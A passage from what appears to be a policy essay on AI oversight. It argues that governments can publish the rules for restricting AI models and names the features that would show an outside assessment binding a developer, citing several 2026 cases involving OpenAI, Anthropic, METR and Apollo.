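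De Mooy accepts that officials need to keep some technical findings secret but argues that they can still publish the rules. The American government has long published how strong encryption must be before export controls apply, while keeping its methods of assessing that strength classified. For AI, officials could name the abilities that trigger a review, set a time limit and publish yearly figures on how many models they restricted. She also wants companies to get written reasons and a right of appeal. None of this would help a hacker much, but it would let outsiders see whether the government treats similar models alike.

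Companies' trade secrets are harder to handle because the same facts about training may be useful both to competitors and to people assessing the danger. METR's right to publicly dispute a redaction is a sensible compromise.

### Evidence that an assessment can bind a developer

A convincing example of an assessment stopping a project would begin with a standard that someone other than the developer had published in advance. The developer would want to go ahead and would lose money by waiting. The example would be stronger if a rival was about to release something similar. An outside assessor would find that the model failed the standard, and the developer would stop until the assessor was satisfied. It would also matter whether the assessor kept its access and funding afterwards.

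Several events of 2026 had some of these features. OpenAI gave up revenue when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it ran the tests and made the decision itself. Anthropic's models went offline in June against the company's wishes, but there was no published standard for taking them offline. METR kept its access after criticizing Anthropic's February report, but the criticism didn't delay a model.

The next good test may come if the European Commission orders a developer to withdraw a profitable model, and the developer must obey, pay the fine or leave the European market. The California lawsuit could provide another if OpenAI loses and a judge orders it to stop some of its testing. Embedded evaluators could supply evidence sooner. Apollo's four months at OpenAI should end around March 2027, and if its report is unfavourable, outsiders will be able to see whether OpenAI changes its plans.
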